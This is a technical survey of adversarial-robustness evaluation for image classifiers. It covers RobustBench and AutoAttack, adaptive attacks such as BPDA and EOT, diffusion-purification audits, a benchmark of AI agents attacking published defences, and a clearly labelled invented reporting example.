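Croce and colleagues admit a classifier to the RobustBench leaderboard only if it generally has non-zero gradients, always gives the same output for the same image, and doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying. They argue that defences which break these rules usually hinder attacks without becoming much more robust, and that no standard attack works reliably on all of them. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if better attacks appear. An excluded defence isn't necessarily weak, but the standard version of AutoAttack is unsuitable for measuring its robustness.

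In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the top CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is the WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. In a table published in September 2026, Habibi and colleagues still treat this model and the April runner-up as the two highest-ranked.

The columns need careful reading. The runner-up scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the leader, but ranks second because another attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Habibi and colleagues quote the 75.28%. The extra-data column can also mislead, because it has a cross for the leader even though the leader used 300 million synthetic images, which appear only in a note.

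### The case for and against a fixed suite

Developers who choose and tune their own attacks have an incentive to use weak ones, which make their defence look better. Croce and Hein found overestimated robustness even in papers that had tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues, and blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning for every new defence. A fixed suite leaves developers nothing to adjust, so a difference between two models can't come from one paper having used more steps than the other.

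However, someone who repeatedly changes a defence and keeps the version with the best AutoAttack score may unintentionally select for whatever AutoAttack misses. The defence with dummy classes, whose accuracy halved under an attack made for it, shows how large the resulting error can be. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that existing attacks with default settings suit existing defences and may well fail on a new one. Croce and colleagues also worry about overadaptation, so they invite outside attacks and publish the best known figure.

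That column gives some idea of how often AutoAttack has been wrong. Of the 99 entries in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, 83 have no recorded result below AutoAttack's, eleven have one that is lower by at most 0.13 points, and five have one that is lower by between 0.37 and 11.1 points. Many of the 83 models may never have been tested with another serious attack, so they are limited evidence that AutoAttack was right. The five models with the largest corrections each add something unusual to an ordinary network, such as a new activation function or a nonlinear mixture of two classifiers, while the eleven with tiny corrections are mostly standard networks with adversarial training.

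AutoAttack therefore gives a good estimate of robust accuracy for a conventional adversarially trained network, but it is only a first test for a model with a new kind of component. Croce and Hein similarly proposed it as the minimum test that any new defence should face.

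## Attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every classifier, whereas an adaptive attack depends on the defence. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the developers have completely specified the defence, using everything known about it and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the attacker may change the attack to match. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, which is no longer a fair test if the developers keep adjusting the model afterwards.

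As a rough test, an attack is adaptive if it would have been different had the defence worked differently. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 100, adding restarts or trying other step sizes doesn't make an attack adaptive, because an auditor can do all of that without knowing how the defence works. Reusing an attack that defeated an earlier defence isn't enough either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers often did this without considering how the attack should change for the new defence.

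### Finding what stops the standard attack

A hypothetical defence rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 16, shifts the image by a few random pixels and passes the result to an ordinary network. Its accuracy under PGD is 80%. An auditor who removes components one at a time might find that accuracy under PGD is 0% for the network alone, 15% with only the shift and 78% with only the rounding. The rounding would then be the main obstacle to the attack, and the auditor could study it alone on a few images before dealing with the shift.

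Real defences can have many more parts, but Tramèr and colleagues found that often only one or two of them mattered. They also found a defence's code more informative than the explanation in its paper. One defence passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic. On a computer, exp(100) is too large for a 32-bit number, so the function made the gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defence. The researchers advise starting with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and adding complexity only when that fails, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack has failed.

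Once the attack can handle the obstacle, the auditor puts the other components back and attacks the complete defence, because a perturbation that defeats one component may not defeat all of them together.

If the attack still fails, the auditor needs to check whether it could have succeeded by running it on a model known to be weak. In the invented example, the auditor can leave out the shift and round to multiples of 2 instead of 16. The network then receives almost the original image, so it must be nearly as vulnerable as it was without the defence, but the rounding still has a slope of zero. An attack that works despite the rounding will reduce accuracy to about 0%. If accuracy stays high, the attack is faulty, and its failure on the full defence was not evidence of robustness.

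### BPDA: replacing a missing gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a technique from Athalye and colleagues for components with no useful slope. The attack runs the real component on the way forward through the network. On the way back, when it computes the gradient, it substitutes a similar function that does have a slope. For components that only clean up the image, the substitute is often the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If h is such a component and L(u, y) is the loss of the classifier behind it, BPDA uses

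$$\nabla_x L(h(x),y)\ \approx\ \nabla_u L(u,y)\Big|_{u=h(x)}$$

At a pixel value of 130, for example, the true slope of the rounding defence is zero, so PGD doesn't change the value. BPDA treats the rounding as if it had a slope of 1. If the network's loss rises by 0.3 for each unit that the rounded value rises, BPDA estimates a slope of 0.3, and PGD raises the pixel value in steps of 2 to 132, 134, 136 and 138. The loss doesn't change at 132 or 134, but the estimated slope stays positive, so PGD keeps going, and by 138 the rounded value has jumped from 128 to 144.

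The substitute has to resemble the component it replaces. If a defence shifts the image three pixels to the right, using the identity function as the substitute assigns each gradient value to a pixel three places from the correct one, so the attack changes the wrong pixels. An auditor should use exact gradients wherever they exist, as they do for this shift.

### EOT: averaging over randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the usual technique for defences that draw new random numbers for each query. The attack computes the gradient for several draws r₁, …, rₙ and follows the average:

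$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[L_r(x,y)\right]\ \approx\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x,y)$$

Suppose a defence shifts the image left or right with equal probability. For one pixel value, the slope of the loss is +3 after a left shift and −1 after a right shift, so raising the value increases the loss by 1 per unit on average. An attack that uses one draw per step moves the value the wrong way half the time. An attack that averages the slope over ten draws moves it the wrong way only if the defence shifts left at most twice, which happens about 5% of the time. Each step then requires ten gradient computations instead of one.

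The auditor then has to score the finished perturbation on fresh draws, because it may work only for the draws used to make it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) combined both techniques, using BPDA through JPEG compression and two noise draws per step, and scored the results on fresh noise. The attack targeted AI agents shown images of web-shop pages rather than a classifier shown photographs, but it still removed most of the apparent robustness of JPEG compression and of added noise.

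### Matching the loss to the decision rule

Correct gradients don't help if the attack follows the wrong loss. The dummy-class defence, which gives every real class a dummy that also counts as the correct answer, has gradients that an attacker can use, but the usual margin loss leads the attack astray. With K real classes, the network has 2K logits, and the dummy for class y has the logit z with index y + K. Yu and colleagues pointed out that an attack succeeds only if this quantity is above zero:

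$$\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i\;-\;\max\left(z_y,\;z_{y+K}\right)$$

A classifier might give a picture of a cat a logit of 5 for "cat", 4 for the cat dummy and 2 for "dog", the highest of the remaining logits. The usual margin loss is 4 − 5 = −1. An attack can raise it to +1 by raising the dummy's logit to 6, but the classifier still predicts "cat". The matched loss falls from −3 to −4, correctly reflecting that the attack has moved further from an error.

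Yu and colleagues' attack follows a weighted mixture of two losses, one for the true class and one for its dummy, with more weight on whichever logit is higher. At 8/255, it gave much lower accuracies than AutoAttack on defences that add dummy classes to three kinds of adversarial training:

| Training combined with dummy classes | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, adapted attack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, adapted attack |
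|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.61% | 29.52% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency | 57.18% | 31.32% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

On CIFAR-10, the MART version came last under AutoAttack but first under the adapted attack. All three CIFAR-10 networks ended below the 43.21% of the similarly sized network from *Fast is better than free*, which used only single-step adversarial training. The adapted attack ran for 1,000 steps and AutoAttack for 4,900, so extra computation can't explain the difference. A figure caption in the same paper gives somewhat different accuracies for the PGD version, 56.80% and 26.42%, but the gap is about 30 points either way.

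Attacks on detectors also need a loss matched to the defence. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change too much in favour of another class. It can detect both PGD examples, which make the network unusually confident in the wrong label, and minimum-norm examples, which are so close to the decision boundary that noise often changes the label back. Its developers had attacked it using PGD with EOT, but had little success, and claimed a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10.

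Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and made the perturbed image's logits match that image's logits as closely as possible. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. EOT had failed the first time because it averaged the wrong loss. When they averaged this logit-matching loss over noise draws, the detector caught none of the images.

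### The 2020 study of thirteen defences

Testing against adaptive attacks was rare in 2017, but by 2020 nearly every paper on a new defence included it. Tramèr and colleagues examined whether these tests were good enough. They chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. The developers of 12 of the defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

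A standard attack can fail against the k-winners-take-all defence for a reason that BPDA with the identity function wouldn't fix. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Changing the image by less than 0.1% can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps from one level to another. The gradient gives the slope on the current level, which is little help in predicting where the jumps lead. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, and the loss fluctuated wildly without reliably moving in the attacker's favour.

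Their final attack took 100 steps, at each one averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image to find the overall slope despite the jumps. This required two million gradient computations per image. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the defence's developers had claimed 13.1% accuracy for an ordinary network with this component and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. The new attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%.

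An adversarially trained network that includes the component and has 0.16% accuracy is far worse than one without it. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same problem in other combined defences. If a component stops PGD from finding adversarial examples during training, the network trains on barely adversarial images and learns little from them.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences for variety and left out defences that seemed likely to fail in the same way, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail. They do show that in 2020 an adaptive test by a defence's own developers was weak evidence of robustness, even when reviewers at a leading conference had accepted it. The new attacks used only already well-known techniques, which the developers could have used themselves. Tramèr and colleagues add that the ideas behind these defences may still have some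 merit, but that nobody had tested them well enough to show it.

### AutoAttack and the best known result

RobustBench's notes give more recent evidence and name the attack behind each correction to an AutoAttack result. Three of the entries below add a component to an adversarially trained network that has its own entry, so comparing the two entries shows how much the component seemed to contribute.

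| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack behind the best known figure | Network without the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | Transfer from the original network | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all, DenseNet-121 | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts | not listed |

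MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes the slope there. A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, the three added components seemed to raise accuracy by 1.57, 1.01 and 4.72 points. The further attacks erased these gains and left the three defended networks 0.61, 2.13 and 2.36 points below the networks they started from. The components may not have made the networks worse, since the original networks did not all face equally varied attacks.

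The transfer attack on the neural ODE defence used an existing technique and required knowing only that the defence was built on a public network. The attack on k-winners-take-all isn't adaptive, and it targets a different network from the one that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16% accuracy.

People who copy only the AutoAttack column miss these corrections. Bunzel, for example, still calls the larger MeanSparse network the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28%.

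### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an incoming image, which is meant to drown out any adversarial perturbation. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise in many small steps, then cleans the image before an ordinary network classifies it. DiffPure, the best-known version, had a reported accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to the top of the adversarial training leaderboard. Later evaluations have lowered this figure by correcting the gradients and changing how they count random draws.

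An exact gradient must be backpropagated through every denoising step, and ordinary backpropagation would need too much memory to store all the intermediate calculations. DiffPure's developers therefore used an approximate gradient. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save only the image after each step. During the backward pass, they reload each image and recalculate that step to get its gradient, which takes longer but makes the full gradient exact.

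Even code meant to compute exact gradients contained errors. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found problems in all the earlier implementations they examined. In some, a rounding difference could make the diffusion model run at slightly different time settings in the forward and backward passes. Others used too few draws for EOT or ignored some of the ways the input image affects the result. With corrected gradients and only 10 attack steps, DiffPure's accuracy was 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier evaluation that also classified a single purified copy of each image.

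A single purified copy is a noisy basis for a score. Imagine a perturbed image that the classifier gets wrong on 10% of draws. Testing it once finds an error 10% of the time, and testing it ten times finds at least one error 65% of the time. But if the defence purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, it will almost never be wrong. The different scoring rules lead to very different results for DiffPure:

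| Evaluation | Gradient | Scoring rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's developers | Approximate | One draw | 70.64% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected | One draw | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 draws | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected | Majority of 10 draws | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected | Any error in 10 draws | 17.19% |

The evaluations don't all use the same classifier or test images, so small differences between the rows mean little. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images, so their 39.45% has a sampling margin of about ±6 points. When they attacked with BPDA, which uses a simple substitute for the whole purification process, majority-vote accuracy was 72.27%, nearly 33 points higher than with the corrected gradients.

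The right scoring rule depends on the threat model. Counting any error in ten draws as a failure is appropriate when an attacker can submit the same image ten times and needs to succeed only once, as a spammer might. It understates the robustness of a service that accepts each image once, and it also lowers clean accuracy because an unperturbed image has ten chances to be misclassified. Du and colleagues warn that stopping at the first failed draw can overstate an attack's strength. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier found this problem in a randomised classifier that mislabelled an unperturbed image on 5% to 10% of attempts. An attack that repeatedly applied random perturbations seemed surprisingly effective, but mostly because of those chance errors.

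Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested a much stronger attacker, who knows the random numbers that the defence will use. Their version of diffusion purification had 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% with EOT, but only 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random numbers. They argue that EOT finds a perturbation that works on average across draws, while the defence uses one draw, for which a different perturbation would be best. They measured a correlation of only 0.17 between the two perturbations.

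They call the 23.7% the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. This claim is too strong if the defence draws new random numbers for every image. An attacker who sees the numbers before choosing a perturbation can always do at least as well as one who has to choose first, so accuracy against an attacker who chooses first may be higher even without gradient masking. The 23.7% is the relevant figure only if the random numbers can leak or be predicted.

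The best evidence for an attacker who doesn't know the draws is the 42.75% from Du and colleagues and the 39.45% from Kassis and colleagues. The two groups got similar figures with different code and different classifiers. Both figures are a little below the 44.04% of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, but clean accuracy is higher with purification, at 91% to 93% compared with 87%.

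A missing gradient can inflate accuracy much more than this. MimicDiffusion, a later defence, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attack has to differentiate it again, which standard software doesn't do by default. The original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient and reported 92.67% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing part and measured 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 draws, or 2.73% when any error in 128 draws counted as a failure.

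### The objection that adaptive attacks depend on skill

These results support the objection that two auditors using adaptive attacks can get very different accuracies for the same defence because one thought of a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues concede much of this. No single strategy worked on all 13 defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

The lack of a standard method does not matter when an attack succeeds, because anyone can check the perturbed images. High accuracy after a failed attack is harder to interpret, because the defence may be strong or the auditor may have missed a better attack.

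Documenting an adaptive attack helps readers judge how well it tested the defence. Readers learn little from the statement that a defence survived an adaptive attack. If the auditor explains that the attack computed gradients by treating a component that moves the image as the identity function, an experienced reader will see that the gradients were wrong. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that adaptive tests were poor partly because papers usually described only the attack that finally worked, so other researchers couldn't learn how to find one. They therefore recorded their initial hypotheses and failed attempts for each defence.

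A well-documented audit can still miss an effective attack because nobody thought of it, and it can include many attacks that had no chance of working. Testing the attacks on a model known to be weak exposes some of the ineffective ones. An attempt by someone who would gain from breaking the defence is better evidence than another by its developers. Adaptive attacks are also a poor basis for ranking defences because the effort behind them varies, so AutoAttack remains more useful for that.

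### How well AI agents write these attacks

AI agents, language models that can write and run code and respond to the results, may reduce the dependence on human skill. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed versions of the images. An attack counts as successful if accuracy on the perturbed images is below half of clean accuracy.

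The agent works in four stages: running the defence, making it differentiable, taking a single FGSM step to check whether the gradient is useful, and extending that step to PGD. In the March 2025 version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best on the research defences. It completed the four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively, so it broke about 21%. It failed at the first stage on 20 defences, often because it couldn't convert complicated image processing into a suitable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. When masked gradients pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix.

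By July 2025, the success rate had risen. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the simplified ones, while the best ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. These models are now well over a year old, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so current agents can probably break many more.

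The scores also somewhat understate the agents' ability, because nobody could have broken every defence by this measure. Even AutoAttack would count as failing on the network from Mądry and colleagues, which keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under that attack. However, some of the defences already had published attacks that the models may have seen in training. The researchers doubt that this helped much, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

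An agent that usually fails can still be worth using in an audit, because attacks are inexpensive and successes are easy to check. In the March study, attacking a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. Failures are harder to interpret. Knowing which of the four stages the agent reached helps, because an agent that never got the defence to run has not tested its robustness.

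## What the report should contain

Audit results, including failed attacks, are hard to interpret unless readers know exactly what the auditor did. A good report contains enough detail for a reader to spot a mistake that the auditor missed. The table below lists the fields it needs and the mistake that each can expose. The last column gives example values for "Model Q", an invented CIFAR-10 classifier with invented figures. Model Q is a WideResNet-28-10 with adversarial training at 8/255 and one unusual layer, which sets internal values close to zero to exactly zero.

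| Field | Mistake it can expose | Entry for Model Q (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Comparing results from different norms, budgets or pixel scales | ℓ∞, with ε from 2/255 to 128/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Any wrong label counts. The attacker knows everything about the model. |
| Checkpoint and code | Taking clean and robust accuracy from different networks | The checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out training images. Parameters, code and library versions are public. |
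| Test images | Choosing images on which the model happens to do well | 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, drawn at random before any attack. The list is public. |
| Clean accuracy | Gaining robustness by failing on unaltered images | 88.0% on the same 1,000 images. An ordinary network with the same architecture scores 95.1%. |
| PGD-20 and PGD-100 at each ε | Stopping the attack too early, or testing only a flattering budget | See the results below. |
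| Step size, loss and restarts | Using steps too short to cross the ball, or a loss whose gradient vanishes | Steps of ε/4 and cross-entropy loss. PGD-20 has one random start. PGD-100 has five, including that one. |
| Gradient-free and suite results | Mistaking gradient masking for robustness | Square Attack with 5,000 queries at every ε. Standard AutoAttack at 8/255: 47.4%. |
| Adaptive attacks, including failures | Never attacking the component that makes the defence unusual | PGD-100 with gradients averaged over ten noisy copies of the image. At 8/255 it left 54.7%, hardly better than plain PGD. |
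| Per-example worst case | Reporting attacks separately, so that no figure counts all known failures | See the results below. |
| Margins of error | Treating a chance difference as a gain | ±2.0 points for clean accuracy and ±3.1 for the worst case at 8/255. One training run. |
| Departures from standard settings | Comparing an easier test with a leaderboard result | A tenth of the usual test images. |

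The code field saves other people the most work. Carlini and colleagues say that the researchers who attacked the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to publish the exact model they evaluated, with a one-line command that runs the whole defence on an image. Developers tend to write code that evaluates the full test set quickly, but an outsider first needs something simple and correct.

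A results file with one row per image is also worth publishing. If it records the smallest ε at which each attack succeeded, readers can recompute every accuracy, find the images on which only one attack succeeded, and make paired comparisons with another model.

The main report can be short. Carlini and colleagues recommend a shorter table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, instead of a massive table of similar ones. They still want the auditor to report all the attack settings and how they were chosen, to show how far the attacks were adapted.

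### Reading the invented results

| ε (in 1/255) | PGD-20, one start | PGD-100, five starts | Square Attack | Worst case over all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 2 | 81.7% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 73.9% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 65.0% | 63.6% | 60.1% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 55.1% | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 37.2% | 32.7% | 28.9% |
| 16 | 24.8% | 22.6% | 17.5% | 15.1% |
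| 32 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 128 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two PGD columns show no sign of a fault. Accuracy never rises with ε, and it reaches zero by 128/255. Going from PGD-20 to PGD-100 lowers accuracy by at most 2.2 points, so the attack seems close to convergence. Accuracy falls by almost 18 points between 8/255 and 12/255, so a fuller audit would also test 10/255.

Square Attack broke more images than PGD-100 at epsilon budgets from 6/255 to 32/255, which suggests gradient masking. At 8/255, Square Attack broke 72 images that PGD-100 did not, while PGD-100 broke 35 that Square Attack did not. The paired difference of 3.7 ± 2.0 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

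AutoAttack shows the same pattern. Its gradient attacks left 53.2% accuracy at 8/255, and Square Attack lowered this to 47.4%.

The likely cause is the unusual layer, which has zero slope wherever it replaces a small value with zero. Averaging gradients over noisy copies failed, perhaps because the noise was too weak to push many values out of the flat region.

The follow-up test is PGD-100 with BPDA, using the identity function in place of the layer. The auditor first checks that this attack works on a copy of Model Q that has been deliberately weakened so that its layer removes only tiny values.

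Suppose the attack passes this check and then reduces the real model's accuracy at 8/255 to 39.6%, or 38.8% when combined with all the earlier attacks. PGD is now far stronger than Square Attack, as expected. The same network without the layer scores 41.0% under the same kinds of attack, so the layer had kept PGD from finding errors but hadn't removed them. The auditor should rerun the other budgets with BPDA and publish the old and new results side by side, so other researchers can see which attack mattered.

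### Wording the claim

Before the follow-up test, the results supported the claim that "on these 1,000 images, true robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is at most 46.5%." The later result of 38.8% is consistent with that claim. The results did not support the claim that "Model Q is 46.5% robust at 8/255", because 46.5% was only an upper bound, and the follow-up test proved this second claim false.

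A claim about CIFAR-10 images in general also needs the margin of error. The interval around 46.5% runs from 43.4% to 49.6%. True robust accuracy on similar images is probably below 49.6%, but 43.4% is not a minimum, because the attacks may have missed errors.

The sentence that gives the accuracy should also give the norm, budget, attacks and number of images, because other people may copy that sentence without the table. Talluri reviewed nine sources on robustness evaluation and found no user studies of how practitioners interpret robustness reports, so none of those sources tested whether readers understand "robust accuracy" on its own as an upper bound.

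### What an audit costs

The main expense is computing gradients. With 10,000 images, 100 steps, five restarts and eight budgets, PGD needs up to

$$10{,}000\times100\times5\times8=40\ \text{million}$$

gradient evaluations. One run of PGD-20 at the same eight budgets needs 1.6 million, a twenty-fifth as many.

The actual number of gradient evaluations is lower if the attack stops at the first success. If PGD-100 accuracies on all 10,000 images matched those in the Model Q table, the images that survived the attack would take about 17 million gradient evaluations. The others would add few, because most successful attacks need only a few steps. A more robust model therefore takes more compute to audit.

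Square Attack can require more computation than PGD. With 5,000 queries per image, it takes up to 50 million forward passes for 10,000 images at a single epsilon budget. Two budgets can therefore take 100 million passes, more than the 80 million forward and backward passes (40 million gradient evaluations) in the whole PGD grid.

An auditor who can't run all of these tests should first cut work that can't change the result, such as attacking images that the model already misclassifies or continuing an attack after it succeeds. Near-duplicate attacks can go next. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. An auditor learns more from running one of these and a different kind of attack than from running both.

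After that, the auditor can limit Square Attack and AutoAttack to the main budget and one or two others. If this still isn't enough, the best remaining cut is to test fewer images. Testing a random 2,500 images instead of 10,000 doubles the margin of error, and testing 1,000 roughly triples it, but the auditor can calculate and report that margin.

An audit that has to be scaled down should cut steps, restarts and variety of attacks last, because nobody can calculate the error that a weaker attack introduces. The only exception is an audit meant to rank two conventional models that differ by about one percentage point. A few hundred images would be too few to rank them, however strong the attack.

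### The 2019 checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) provides a precedent for most of these fields in a checklist of 25 items, divided into three groups. The first group covers severe flaws that could invalidate an evaluation, such as a missing threat model, no adaptive attacks or no accuracy curve. The second covers common pitfalls, including attacks that have not converged and a lack of testing with gradient-free attacks. The third applies to fewer defences and includes testing with random noise and with parts of the defence removed.

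The researchers included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations whose flaw it would have revealed. They expected the common mistakes to change and called the checklist a living document. The version described here dates from 18 February 2019.

They also warn against following it mechanically. In the first item they tell readers to keep thinking about the evaluation, and in the introduction they call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete one. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, while the network from Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest of its time, did not satisfy them all. An auditor could tick the item on adaptive attacks after running one that had no chance of working, as the developers of many of the defences broken in 2020 had done.

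Filling in every field of the template above doesn't make an audit sound, and some fields may not suit a particular defence. An auditor who leaves out a field should explain why, so that readers know the omission was deliberate.

Two of the checklist's priorities now look wrong. The checklist puts the per-example worst case in the third group, among the special cases, although every audit with more than one attack needs it. It also omits the number of test images and the margin of error. Carlini and colleagues were worried about weak attacks, which had caused much larger errors, but the margin of error matters now that many papers report gains of only a point or two.

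If a paper claimed 99% accuracy for a defence and later researchers reduced it to 80%, new papers should quote the 80% when comparing against that defence, as the checklist advises. Carlini and colleagues also object to concluding that defence A is better against one attack and defence B against another. The comparison should use each defence's worst case over all attacks, under the same threat model.

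### Reporting practice in 2026

Three papers from June 2026 show how far current practice follows this advice. All three propose a defence and report clean accuracy and results from at least part of AutoAttack, but each omits a different part of the recommended reporting.

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) discloses reducing the test to fit on the one GPU available. The defence replaces a network's final decision rule, which usually computes a weighted sum of the network's internal features for each class. The new rule measures how far those features are from a typical example of each class, and the typical example is calculated partly from the other images in the same batch.

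The field for departures should state each departure and estimate its effect. For example, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang used a fixed quarter of the test images, ran the gradient attacks for 40 steps instead of 100, and left out FAB, AutoAttack's minimum-norm attack. The supplement lists all three departures and estimates that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points above those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

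Wang argues that the 0.5 points don't affect comparisons because every model faced the same settings. This would be true if the shorter attack missed equally many errors on each model. But the leaderboard comparison covers only the original networks, and Wang acknowledges that the new decision rule obscures gradients. A 40-step attack may therefore miss many more errors on the modified networks.

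Wang adapted the attack to this problem by generating perturbations on two substitutes, the original network and a smoother version of the defence, and testing them on the real defence. Wang then ran Square Attack as a further check. Wang also reports that an earlier version of the defence, which relied only on the current batch, had no genuine robustness.

The protocol defines the final result as the lowest accuracy across the attacks. If this means the lowest accuracy under any single attack, it could be higher than the per-example worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly under every attack. An audit of this defence should also state the batch size and which images shared a batch, because the same image could get a different label in a different batch.

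The sample size matters for Wang's smaller gains. On CIFAR-10, the new rule raised the measured accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 74.1% to 76.4%. On CIFAR-100, another network gained 0.4 points, or ten images out of 2,500. If the two versions disagreed on 27 or more images, a ten-image gain could be due to chance.

Wang ran the gradient attacks on a quarter of the images with 40% of the steps, which took about a tenth of the compute of the full attacks. For a defence that obscures gradients, it would have been better to use the same compute to run all 100 steps on 1,000 images. The margin of error at 76.4% would have grown from ±1.7 to ±2.6 points, but the attack would have been at its standard length.

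Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, come closest to the template at a single budget. For 8/255, they report clean accuracy, FGSM, PGD-20 and PGD-100 with steps of ε/10, and C&W, an attack that follows a margin loss, here for 30 steps. They also give the per-example worst case over these attacks, and AutoAttack. Their defence is a small module that rescales a network's internal values. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training:

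| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W | Worst case | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | 85.04% | 49.12% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 46.05% | 44.28% |
| Trained with the module, then tested with it off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 48.87% | 51.62% | 48.73% | 46.72% |
| Trained and tested with the module | 84.37% | 58.66% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 51.04% | 47.28% |

Like Model Q, the full defence has a visible warning sign. Its accuracy falls only 1.65 points from PGD-20 to PGD-100, which suggests convergence, but AutoAttack lowers it by almost 10 more points. C&W also breaks more images in 30 steps than PGD does in 100.

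Gonçalves and colleagues included the middle row to show that the module works best when it is on. Switching it on raises accuracy by 8.14 points under PGD-100 but only 0.56 points under AutoAttack, so most of the PGD gain probably comes from making the attack harder to run. The gain under AutoAttack comes mainly from training with the module, which adds 2.44 points even when the module is off during the test. A simple follow-up test would create perturbations with the module off and classify them with it on.

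Readers can work this out from the paper's AutoAttack column, but the text highlights a gain of 4.99 points in the worst case over the paper's own attacks, while the gain under AutoAttack is only 3.00 points. The same tables show that PGD and AutoAttack can rank models in opposite orders. Adding CAS, an older module, raises the network's PGD-100 accuracy from 47.51% to 48.93% but lowers its AutoAttack accuracy from 44.28% to 43.40%.

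*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method meant to stop networks relying on misleading backgrounds. Its main tables cover one budget, but it also plots accuracy at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24/255, and for 10 to 500 attack steps at 8/255. The accuracy curves are a clear improvement on a single figure, but they end at 24/255, far below the budgets at which accuracy has to reach zero.

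Steady accuracy at high step counts can't show that a defense does more than obstruct the attack, since gradient masking can also produce it. Luo and colleagues draw this conclusion about their method from such a result. On CIFAR-10, their network has 61.11% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 54.56% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed a substantial number of errors.

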